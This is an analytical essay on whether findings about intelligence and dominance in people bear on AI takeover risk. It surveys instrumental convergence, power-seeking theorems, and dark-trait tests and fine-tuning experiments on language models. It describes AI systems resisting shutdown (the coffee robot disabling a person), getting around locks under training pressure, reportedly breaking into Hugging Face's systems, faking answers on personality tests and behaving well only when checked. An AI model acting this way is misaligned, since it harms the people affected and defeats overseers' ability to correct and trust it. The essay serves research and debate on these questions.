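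Psychologists have mostly looked for straight-line relations between intelligence and personality, although *Linear and nonlinear associations between general intelligence and personality in Project TALENT (2014)* points out that there is no reason to expect them in advance. Austin, Deary and colleagues tested for curved relations in four large data sets in *Relationships between ability and personality* and found none. This makes a sharp bend within the ordinary range less likely, but such a test has little power at the extremes, where there are very few people.

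Studies of gifted people help a little. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* reviews earlier research on giftedness and compares members of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, with the general population. In the earlier research, gifted people were about half a standard deviation more open to experience than others, and gifted students were about a quarter of a standard deviation less neurotic. Researchers had found no other consistent difference in the five main personality traits, which include agreeableness. But Mensa members choose to join, and they may differ from equally intelligent people who don't.

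### Which findings hold up

The correlation of about .10 between intelligence and dominance is the most robust. It doesn't depend on Project Talent, later careers or sex differences. Part of it may reflect family background, so the evidence that more intelligent people are slightly more dominant is stronger than the evidence that intelligence makes them more dominant.

The near-zero correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism also holds up fairly well. Intelligent people may understate how manipulative they are, but correcting for this would probably still leave a weak correlation. The positive correlation among students is less trustworthy, because admissions could have produced it. For psychopathy, the direction of the correlation is more certain than its size. Range restriction and the selection of prisoners could both have made the −.07 estimate too weak, but much of the −.32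 probably comes from differences between the seven groups.

These distortions most weaken the claim that intelligent people are kinder. The correlation between intelligence and compassion disappears when Project Talent is excluded. The links with giving and nonviolence shrink when researchers compare members of the same family, but they don't disappear, and they come from records rather than self-reports. The evidence that more intelligent people behave somewhat better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they feel more compassion.

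## The argument from human psychology to AI systems

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, cite human psychology as a reason not to fear that capable AI will seize power. Part of their argument is about where motives come from, and part is about how people differ. The correlations between intelligence and personality are relevant only to the second part.

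### Pinker's and LeCun's argument

In its fullest form, the argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal. It doesn't determine what the goal is.
2. People want to dominate others because natural selection gave our species that wish as well as its intelligence.
3. Even among people, the two come apart. Many highly intelligent people have little wish to dominate, and the people in power are rarely the most intelligent.
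4. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
5. Capable AI systems will therefore not want to dominate us unless someone gives them that goal.

Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* sets out the first two steps most clearly. In humans, Pinker writes, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", but no law makes intelligent agents megalomaniacs. In a video for Big Think, Pinker gives women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence that tends not to want to subjugate anyone. On this view, people who expect clever machines to take over are projecting alpha-male psychology onto them.

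The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. They argued that AI never needed a survival instinct, so its intelligence can "serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun went further in an interview quoted in Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023): "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate." He said the two aren't linked even in humans, since otherwise Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

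Both men still hold these views, though they now also emphasize other reasons. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most AI doom scenarios preposterous. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker first argues that nobody can treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through people to superintelligence. He returned to the dispute in November, in a long essay and then in a podcast, Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), which discusses whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

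In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction because current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, as Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 reported. This claim about ability could stop being true as the systems improve, whereas the 2019 argument was supposed to hold however capable they became.

### Women, elephants and Einstein

A single group of intelligent people with no wish to dominate would refute the idea that intelligence always brings that wish. Women are a reasonable choice because they have about the same average intelligence as men, so any sex difference in the wish to dominate must come from something else. But that difference is smaller than Pinker's joke implies. Even in the two samples described earlier where men had a stronger coercive motive, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man on that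 motive 44% of the time in one sample and 35% in the other, if scores are normally distributed.

Zador and LeCun also draw evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, although the males sometimes fight over them. Males and females of the same species presumably differ little in intelligence, so intelligence can't explain the contrast. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, but the link with testosterone is weak in humans. Their description of the males suggests a simpler explanation, that males fight where winning brings mates. That leaves open what an AI system would do if it stood to gain from taking control.

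Einstein's life is weak evidence because he may have wanted power without having it, and one person can't show whether intelligence and dominance are correlated. If the correlation is .11, about 37% of people with an IQ of 145 should still be less dominant than average.

These examples all support the first step, that intelligence doesn't determine what someone wants. But many people who worry about AI accept that step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He takes it as a reason for concern, because a very capable system need not share our goals. The dispute is therefore about whether the fifth step follows.

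### Level and slope

A simple equation separates what the human correlations can tell us from what they can't. Let *X* be intelligence and *Y* the strength of the wish for power:

$$Y = a + bX + e$$

If *X* is zero for a person of average intelligence, *a* is the level of the wish in such a person. The slope *b* is how much the wish changes with each step up in intelligence, and *e* covers everything else that makes people differ. If *e* is unrelated to intelligence, the covariance from which researchers calculate the correlation is

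$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y) = b \operatorname{Var}(X)$$

The correlation does not depend on the level *a*. If everyone's desire for power increased by the same amount, the correlation would not change. Psychologists usually report scores as distances from the human average, which removes the shared level before they begin the analysis.

A correlation of zero between IQ and a motive doesn't show that people lack the motive. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, for example, and that wish may well be unrelated to IQ.

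The correlation of about .11 between intelligence and dominance is an estimate of *b* in humans. An AI system has its own *a* and *b*, and neither has to match ours. The claim that AI didn't evolve is about *a*. It may be right, but the human correlations don't support it, because they would be the same if evolution had given us ten times the wish for power or a tenth of it.

The equation is also unreliable for values of *X* that no human has reached. Psychologists have little data even at three standard deviations above the human average, and a line that fits the human data need not continue beyond them. So we can't reliably use the slope of .11 to predict that a system ten standard deviations above the average would have a stronger wish for power than 86% of people.

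There is reason to expect the relationship between intelligence and seeking control to bend at higher levels of ability, at least in behavior, because greater ability can make an attempt worth the risk. If an attempt to seize control of an organization gains 100 points when it succeeds and loses 900 when it fails, it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 90%. If the cleverest person has a 20% chance and the average person a 1% chance, neither tries, and a researcher finds no correlation between intelligence and attempted takeovers. A system with a 95% chance might try, even though its motivation to gain control is no stronger than theirs.

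Pinker has made a version of this objection himself. In a 2022 statement published in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he calls general intelligence irrelevant to AI safety. He writes that it measures differences among people "within the restricted range they occupy", and compares it to an overall pentathlon score, from which we can learn nothing about how bodies work. If general intelligence can't be extrapolated to AI, neither can its correlation with dominance, so the third step of the argument offers no reassurance about machines.

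Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, replied that the birth canal and the brain's need for energy constrained human intelligence, so there is little reason to think it is near the physical maximum. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, adds that researchers have found something like general intelligence in rats, in primates and across animal species. Newer AI models also tend to be better than older ones at many unrelated tasks, from translation to forecasting. If Alexander is right, it makes sense to place AI models on a scale of general ability. We would still have to measure how their behavior changes along that scale.

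None of these findings shows that AI is dangerous. Even the small positive correlation between intelligence and dominance in people is not evidence that intelligent machines will be ruthless.

### Power as a means to other goals

The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is that an AI system could seek power without any drive to dominate, because power helps with most goals. On this view, it could also harm people without any hostility toward them, as a builder harms frogs by draining a pond.

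The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system that wants to cure a disease, win at chess or make money will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and prevents others from changing its goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals pursue the same means. People also often want power because it helps them achieve other goals.

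Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a scenario of this type from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander coauthored. In it, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies with factories and then kills nearly everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment". The AI in this scenario doesn't act from an urge to dominate, so showing that it would lack such an urge doesn't make the scenario less likely.

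Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a simpler example in an online discussion of Zador and LeCun's article. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 5% chance that a person nearby will switch it off. The robot succeeds 95% of the time if it leaves the person alone and 100% of the time if it first disables the person. Since it has no other goal, disabling the person is the better plan, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

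LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and that designers could add more when they noticed bad behavior. In the example, if coffee is worth 1 point, any penalty above 0.05 for disabling someone is enough to stop the robot from doing it. That works for a danger the designer has thought of, but it is harder to put a suitable penalty on every harmful shortcut that a more inventive system might find. A system that can anticipate a change to its objective also has a reason to prevent it. Still, LeCun rightly shifts the question to whether engineers can do this well enough, and in doing so he gives up the claim that lack of a dominance instinct makes AI safe on its own.

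In the 2019 essay, Pinker instead calls such scenarios self-refuting, because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions. Pinker argues that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. But this fits poorly with the first step of the argument, that being smart is different from wanting something. If that is true, understanding our wishes is also different from wanting to fulfill them. A swindler, for example, may understand perfectly what a customer wants and not care.

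The same essay says that an AI with a will to power would be an "impotent brain in a vat" without human help. That argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because people routinely give AI agents access to computers and the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the barriers meant to contain them were badly designed (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He may be right on both points, but if agents can break into another company's systems while only doing what they were asked to do, the absence of a wish to dominate is not much protection.

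The human findings provide one piece of weak evidence against the strongest versions of instrumental convergence. If power were useful for nearly every goal, and intelligent people were better at seeing what is useful, they should want power noticeably more than others do, but they want to lead only slightly more, if at all. This evidence is weak because people are similar in ability, seizing power is risky for all of them, and most human goals, such as a happy family or an interesting job, don't require much power.

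### How strong the instrumental reason is

Some researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. Suppose an agent can go through either of two doors, the first leading to one outcome and the second to three. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the best one lies behind the second door 75% of the time. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the figure is 99%. An agent with a randomly chosen goal will therefore tend to keep its options open and avoid being switched off, which is like the door with a single outcome. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general versions of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

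The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the idea in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow finds that even when an agent's desires are random, rationality makes some choices more likely than others. The agent will tend to leave less to chance, protect its current desires and choose actions that allow more choices later. But Gallow finds no similar tendency to pursue the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that these results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

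The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems fall well short of establishing that artificial agents would disempower humanity. Keeping options open can be harmless, as when a student puts off choosing a major or a traveler buys a refundable ticket. To show that an agent would attempt a takeover, one must also show that it would want far more power than it has, and that taking this power from people would be worth the effort and risk.

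Developers also train an AI system on particular tasks and reject versions that behave badly, so its goals aren't drawn at random. The theorems describe agents that always choose the best action for their goal, and trained systems don't always do so. Turner has since become one of the sharper critics of using the theorems to predict what real training will produce.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to answer part of this objection in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). Many different goals can fit the same training rewards, because they lead to the same actions in every situation that came up in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent ends up with one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it could avoid being shut down. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it probably will. The result depends on the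 agent having a goal in this sense, and on the training rewards leaving open whether it would avoid shutdown. Developers who train a system to accept shutdown are trying to remove the second condition.

Another answer doesn't assume that an AI's goals are random. Companies want agents that can run a project for weeks, and a long, ambitious task gives an agent more reason to acquire money, access and influence than a short one does. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, put great weight on this. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, that they will very probably be the wrong ones, and that the expected result is human extinction. This conclusion depends heavily on the second claim, because an agent that wants to finish a project without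 breaking the law or deceiving its employer has far less use for power than one that wants only to finish it.

The critics have shown that instrumental convergence alone doesn't make a takeover likely, but not that power is useless to an AI system with a demanding task. How much power a system would seek depends on its goals, the period they cover, and what it could lose by trying, none of which the human correlations measure.

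### Human text and training rewards

An AI system could also acquire something like a human wish for power by learning from human writing, without evolving it. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it by people. To predict what a jealous courtier writes to the king, the model has to capture how ambition and flattery work. Natural selection gave people those motives, and the model learned from what people wrote about them.

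LeCun's remarks in Seoul fit this better than they fit the 2019 article. According to Park, LeCun said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI mostly reproduces accumulated human knowledge. Such a system can presumably reproduce human scheming too. LeCun also said that developers can adjust models so that they don't give dangerous answers.

A model trained on human text can portray ambition without being ambitious, as a novelist can. The text also contains generosity, patience and many warnings about tyrants. After this first stage, developers train the model further to behave like a helpful assistant, which makes some of the characters it can portray much more likely than others. Learning from text therefore lets a model draw on human motives but doesn't determine which ones will guide its behavior.

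Later training makes rewarded behavior more common. In an invented example, an agent that needs a locked file finishes 60% of its tasks if it asks for permission and 80% if it gets around the lock. At first, it gets around the lock 5% of the time. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each behavior by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The odds of getting around the lock grow by a third each round, and after ten rounds the agent does it 48% of the time.

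If graders instead notice and reject enough of these cases to cut the success rate from 80% to 50%, the share falls below 1%. Real training is much more complicated, but it too can make a system more grasping or more deferential, depending on which behavior is rewarded. The system doesn't need to have a wish to dominate beforehand.

This also weakens the fourth step of the argument. *The Selfish Machine* quotes and questions Zador and LeCun's statement that AI skipped natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies will act as a kind of natural selection that favors selfish systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that this selection will be more like the domestication of dogs, since people choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. They agree that the danger would be serious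 if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without supervision.

Dog breeding is the better comparison for now, because companies discard models that customers dislike. But breeders select for what they can see, so selection by developers won't fix a model that behaves well only when someone is checking.

### Learning from how people acquire their values

Turner and Quintin Pope use the human case more hopefully in *Humans Provide an Untapped Wealth of Evidence About Alignment* (2022). They propose studying how individual people come to hold their values. They argue that humans are the only general intelligence we know of that regularly ends up caring about other people, so researchers should find out how that happens before trying to design it from first principles.

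Turner argues that genes can't directly specify most of what people care about. A genome has no obvious way to pick out the idea of honesty or of a particular friend in a brain that hasn't yet learned it. It can supply simpler things, such as a liking for sweetness and a way of learning from experience. Yet most people grow up caring about their families, and many care about strangers. If a fairly simple reward system plus a lot of learning can produce this, training might produce it in AI too.

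Pope and Turner's hypothesis, shard theory, describes how values might form. A baby tastes juice, and the reward strengthens whatever led up to it, such as reaching for the cup. Later the child makes plans to get juice. On this account, values are many separate learned impulses, each active only in some situations, and they needn't add up to a single goal that the person pursues whatever the consequences. By the same logic, a child who keeps getting its way by bossing others around might come to enjoy bossing for its own sake. The theory is speculative, but it concerns the process that sets the level *a*, which the correlations leave out.

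This approach has its own difficulties. Evolution may have shaped the brain's reward system in important ways, such as making a parent's smile rewarding, and nobody knows all of them. Children also grow up over many years, among people about as strong as themselves who can refuse to play with them. Even so, some people turn out callous. An AI system that learns by a similar method from very different rewards could easily end up with different values.

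Still, psychologists could investigate which experiences make people honest. The Israeli soldiers who rolled a die in private could all have lied safely, and many evidently didn't. Learning why those soldiers were honest would be more useful to AI developers than another estimate of the correlation between honesty and IQ.

### How far to change one's mind

The human findings may still be some evidence about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that capable AI is safe by default, meaning that it won't seek power over people unless someone makes it do so. They then learn that more intelligent people are hardly more power-hungry or manipulative than others. How much this should change their estimate depends on how much more likely the finding is if capable AI is safe by default than if it isn't.

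The ratio is probably close to 1. Evolution, hormones, upbringing and institutions could have produced the human correlations whether or not AI training produces safe systems. As an invented figure, let the finding be 1.2 times as likely if capable AI is safe by default. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

$$\frac{.30 \times 1.2}{.30 \times 1.2 + .70} \approx .34$$

So someone who gives the hypothesis a 30% probability should raise it to 34%. Raising it to 50% would require the finding to be 2.3 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, which seems hard to justify.

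It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. Women's intelligence, Einstein's lack of power and the near-zero correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism all illustrate the same point, that intelligence and the wish to dominate are only loosely connected in people. Someone who treated them as three independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.2, would arrive at 43%.

A finding about humans deserves more weight as evidence about AI systems if its cause is also present in AI training. The causes below are the most likely, but few are firmly established.

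| Finding in people | Likely cause | Does AI training supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people want some rank or influence | Natural selection, and the practical uses of power | Not natural selection. Human text and training rewards may have a similar effect, and power can be useful to an AI system too |
| More intelligent people are slightly more dominant | Success at tasks, confidence, and being given responsibility | Partly. Training can reward taking the initiative, and companies give more capable models more to do |
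| Intelligence is almost unrelated to Machiavellianism | Manipulation has costs as well as benefits, and clever people have other ways to succeed | Only if graders catch manipulation and honest methods earn as much reward |
| More intelligent people are slightly less impulsive and criminal | Self-control, better prospects and more to lose | Training can improve self-control. A model has no career or freedom to lose in the ordinary sense |
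| People seek power for protection and independence | Others can exploit or control them | Possibly. Shutdown or restrictions can keep a system from finishing its task |
| More intelligent groups cooperate more in repeated games | Foresight, fewer errors, and partners who can retaliate | Training can supply foresight. Retaliation depends on how people use the system |
| More intelligent people give more and lie less in some studies | Possibly moral concern, partly from family background | Partly. Text and feedback can teach concern for others, but they can also teach the appearance of it |
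| The most intelligent people rarely rule | Many rivals, the need for allies, and institutions that limit individuals | No. These limits come from outside, and a far more capable system might get around them |

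## Dark-trait tests and training experiments on language models

Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaires that psychologists give people. They put a statement such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" into the prompt, ask for a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and score the answers as they would a person's. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note in *Personality Without Persons?* that people increasingly use such scores to compare AI systems and support claims about governing them, although psychologists developed and validated the questionnaires for humans.

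A person's Machiavellianism score is informative because the person would probably get a similar score next month, the test's statements measure roughly the same thing, and high scorers behave somewhat differently from low scorers. Language models do rather badly by all three standards.

### What a questionnaire score means for a model

Models' scores are fairly stable when the context around the questions stays the same. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found very little variation between five repeated tests under neutral conditions. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Scores on the Big Five personality traits varied about 40% less afterward.

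But small changes to the test can shift the scores. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million responses from 25 models, including some to the Short Dark Triad. They found that reordering the questions could change the results considerably, and that questionnaires adapted for language models were about as unstable as the human versions.

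More seriously, models often respond to the answer scale more than to the statements. Good questionnaires include reversed statements to detect this. For example, "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it, so a person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a questionnaire of 300 statements. Average answers to the two kinds of neuroticism statement correlated −.82 among people but +.68 among models, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. Five models gave the same number every time.

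If *r* is that correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from favoring high or low numbers is

$$\text{share from bias} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

For neuroticism, this gives 9% in people and 84% in models. Across the Big Five, it gives 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. The more capable models had less of this bias, but it didn't disappear.

The Short Dark Triad is vulnerable to this bias because only five of its 27 statements are reversed. A model that answered 4 to every statement would average 3.6, and one that answered 2 to every statement would average 2.4. The first would appear to have much stronger dark traits, although neither model's answers depended on the content of the statements.

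*MindShift* (2025) defends the use of human questionnaires. It reports that when a prompt described a trait, large models' scores on the MMPI, a clinical personality test, moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. Reliability was around .8, similar to that in people. But an actor could also change their scores on request. Meyer and colleagues found even higher reliability, .85 to .96, on questionnaires with few or no reversed statements, but almost none on questionnaires that balanced regular and reversed statements. High reliability may therefore show only that a model keeps favoring the same end of the scale.

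Researchers also disagree about comparing models with people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must first show that a test works the same way in both. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) replies that questionnaires often fail this requirement even between human cultures. That objection is fair when the discrepancy is small, but here a strong negative correlation became a strong positive one.

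Writing new questions for models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five consistent factors in models' answers, including responsiveness and guardedness, none of which clearly matched a Big Five trait. But the models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on questions about imagined situations, even when both kinds of question were meant to measure the same tendency.

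Test scores also predict models' behavior poorly. Han and colleagues gave 12 models tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between trait scores and task behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but hardly affected their sycophancy.

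Trait tests predict language models' behavior poorly partly because broad traits are poor predictors of specific acts, even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they would play a card game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the correlation between stated intentions and behavior averaged .40 across three of the four tasks, about as high as in people. Big Five scores still did not predict the models' behavior.

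In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from .67 to .53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07. Overall, nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive link. An earlier answer seems to work partly as an instruction while it remains in the conversation. These correlations describe how one model varies when researchers change its settings, so they don't show which of two models is more honest.

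### Models that fake good or bad

People sometimes distort their answers when the result matters to them, as job applicants do. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, looked for similar behavior in seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each dark triad trait, the models chose what to do in about 1,000 everyday situations. Each situation had four options, two of which reflected the trait, and a model's score was the percentage of situations in which it chose one of those two. The researchers shuffled the options so that a model's preference for a certain position wouldn't affect its score.

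For the baseline, they told the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Machiavellianism scores were the highest and narcissism scores were lower, while most psychopathy scores were close to zero. The researchers then described four settings in which a good or bad impression might help, without saying how to answer:

| | Job | Court |
|---|---|---|
| **A good impression helps** | A post at a psychological treatment center | A review of readiness to return to society |
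| **A bad impression may help** | A senior post that involves decisions harmful to employees | An assessment that could lead to treatment instead of severe punishment |

Most models chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic options when a good impression would help, and more when a bad impression might help. The job settings generally had larger effects than the court settings. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because a score near zero can't fall much further.

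The shifts were far larger when the researchers explicitly told the models to project a "ruthless strategic profile" for the senior job. Most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. Under these instructions, 37% to 61% of GPT-4.1's responses were missing or filtered, especially in the court setting, but its remaining answers still shifted strongly.

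A model that obeys an instruction to seem ruthless isn't really faking. The smaller shifts are more interesting because nobody told the models which impression to give. The models may have worked out which answers would help, or matched the tone of the setting, since people write more kindly about treatment centers than about layoffs.

Both explanations make the baseline scores harder to interpret. A promise of privacy is another setting that could affect the answers, and a model may recognize a personality test despite the promise. A psychopathy score near zero could mean that the model would rarely choose a callous act, or only that it gives acceptable answers on tests. Popa and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it compares test answers only with other test answers.

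### Training on dark-trait questionnaires

Training changes the model itself, whereas a prompt affects only one conversation. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, training them further on a small set of completed personality questionnaires.

For Machiavellianism, the researchers used the 20 statements of Mach-IV and 16 from the Machiavellian Personality Scale, and paired each statement with the most Machiavellian answer. They made similar sets for narcissism and psychopathy, and a combined set of about 140 statements. They reworded some statements so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which kept the models from merely learning to agree. They also trained versions on the opposite answers, for a total of 56 trained models.

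None of the training examples contained an instruction to lie or hurt anyone, but the change spread well beyond the training material. The Short Dark Triad shares no statements with that material. In the dilemmas below, the model decided whether to endorse a harmful act, and in the lying game it advised another player who didn't know the payoffs.

| Measure | Before training | Machiavellian training | Narcissistic training | Psychopathic training |
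|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Endorsed harm without a good enough reason | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Endorsed harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Honest messages that helped the other player, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

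The trained models had also become less useful in general and worse at following instructions, so confusion could explain part of the change in their scores. The dilemmas and the lying game offered two choices each, so a model that answered at random would endorse harm half the time and, on average, tell 1.5 lies and send 1.5 honest messages. Most of the scores moved toward those values. But confusion can't explain why models endorsed harm for a greater good about 70% of the time, up from 50%, or why their dark triad scores rose well past the middle of the scale.

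Lulla and colleagues gave the same measures to 318 people and concluded that the trained models closely mirrored antisocial humans. The people and the models were similar in several ways. More Machiavellian people endorsed more harm for a greater good, and more narcissistic people told slightly more selfish lies. Narcissistic people and the models with narcissistic training both described themselves as better at understanding emotions.

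But the match between people and models is looser than the researchers suggest. Their statistical model of narcissism predicted new people's scores less accurately than guessing the average would have, so the human pattern for that trait is unreliable. Training also increased two behaviors in language models that didn't help predict the corresponding traits in people. Machiavellian training increased selfish lying, and psychopathic training more than doubled the share of needless harm that models endorsed.

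Whichever trait the researchers trained, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism. The training seems mostly to have produced one generally unpleasant character rather than three distinct ones.

### Exploitation without deception

Researchers can also alter a model while it runs, without retraining it, by strengthening or weakening features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with particular ideas. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model respond to 140 dark-trait statements, once as a manipulator and once as a kind person, and looked for features that were much more active in the manipulator's answers. They picked three, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

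Strengthening all three together changed some answers a lot and others not at all. All scores run from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Unaltered model | Features strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Short Dark Triad, average | 2.56 | 3.31 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Understanding other people's emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 |
| Would report a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Would claim credit for a team's work | 2.00 | 4.00 |
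| Would let a colleague take the blame | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Would hide a car's defect from a buyer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model's answers in a lying game like the one above didn't change either. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes in the model. They suggest that safety training has focused on lying and guarded less against other antisocial tendencies.

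In people, the concept of Machiavellianism combines lying with taking advantage of others. If one can change without the other in a model, a single Machiavellianism score could hide which one has changed. A developer who tested only for lying could approve a model that readily takes advantage of people.

The evidence for this separation is still weak. It comes from one model, with five runs per condition, and the lying game probably didn't measure lying. The model kept recommending the second option even after the researchers swapped the payoffs. Its answers in the game stayed the same when the researchers prompted it to be deeply Machiavellian, although that prompt moved its answers about everyday situations almost to the top of the scale.

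The two questions about blame and the car are better evidence. The Machiavellian prompt raised the average across all 12 everyday situations to 4.83, which would have been impossible if the answers to those two questions had stayed at 1. So the prompt changed these answers, but strengthening the features didn't.

Still, two questions can't establish the boundary between exploitation and deception. The altered model was more willing to leave a misunderstanding uncorrected when doing so benefited it, which Berg and Lulla count as exploitation. It also endorsed hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, and many people would call both responses deceptive.

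Berg and Lulla also tried three features they had chosen by label, such as "Narcissistic". Strengthening these raised the Short Dark Triad average to 2.96 but left the answers about everyday situations practically unchanged. A model can therefore describe itself as darker without choosing darker acts. The model endorsed more harm in moral dilemmas, but it also did this when the researchers weakened the original dark features, so those answers may change under almost any disturbance.

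### Changing character without losing ability

If character and ability are separate in AI models, it should be possible to change one without changing the other much. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, measured both. They set the models' personalities with prompts instead of training. For low conscientiousness, for example, the prompt described someone extremely messy, irresponsible and lazy. The models then took tests that included moral judgment, truthfulness and general knowledge.

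Low conscientiousness lowered three models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points and also substantially reduced their scores on general knowledge. High extraversion lowered truthfulness scores by about 5 to 9 points but had little effect on general knowledge.

The clearest separation came from a prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism to imitate the dark triad. Scores for everyday moral judgment fell by 26 points in GPT-4.1 and 22 in Llama 3 70B, but general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points in each. Oddly, low conscientiousness alone lowered general knowledge scores much more. Fitz and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can cause large swings, which may be the reason.

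These prompts told the models to match their answers to the description. A model playing a careless, unkind person may choose the wrong moral answer because it suits the part, even if it could identify the right one. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can change how a model uses its abilities while leaving most of them intact, but it doesn't show that training can do the same.

Lulla and colleagues' experiment provides only part of the missing evidence. Training on as few as 36 questionnaire answers shifted models' dispositions across several tests, and training on the opposite answers lowered their dark triad scores. But the trained models lost general usefulness. The researchers attribute this to the short, uniform answers in the training examples, so more varied examples might avoid the loss. Altering internal features has limits too. When Berg and Lulla strengthened five features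 instead of three, at the same intensity, the model gave no usable answers in nine of the 12 everyday situations.

Training can clearly make a model more or less antisocial on these tests. It can probably do so with little loss of ability, though these experiments have not yet shown this. If so, a model's general ability would be a poor guide to its character, because developers could train two equally capable models to behave very differently.

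## Capability and misconduct across AI models

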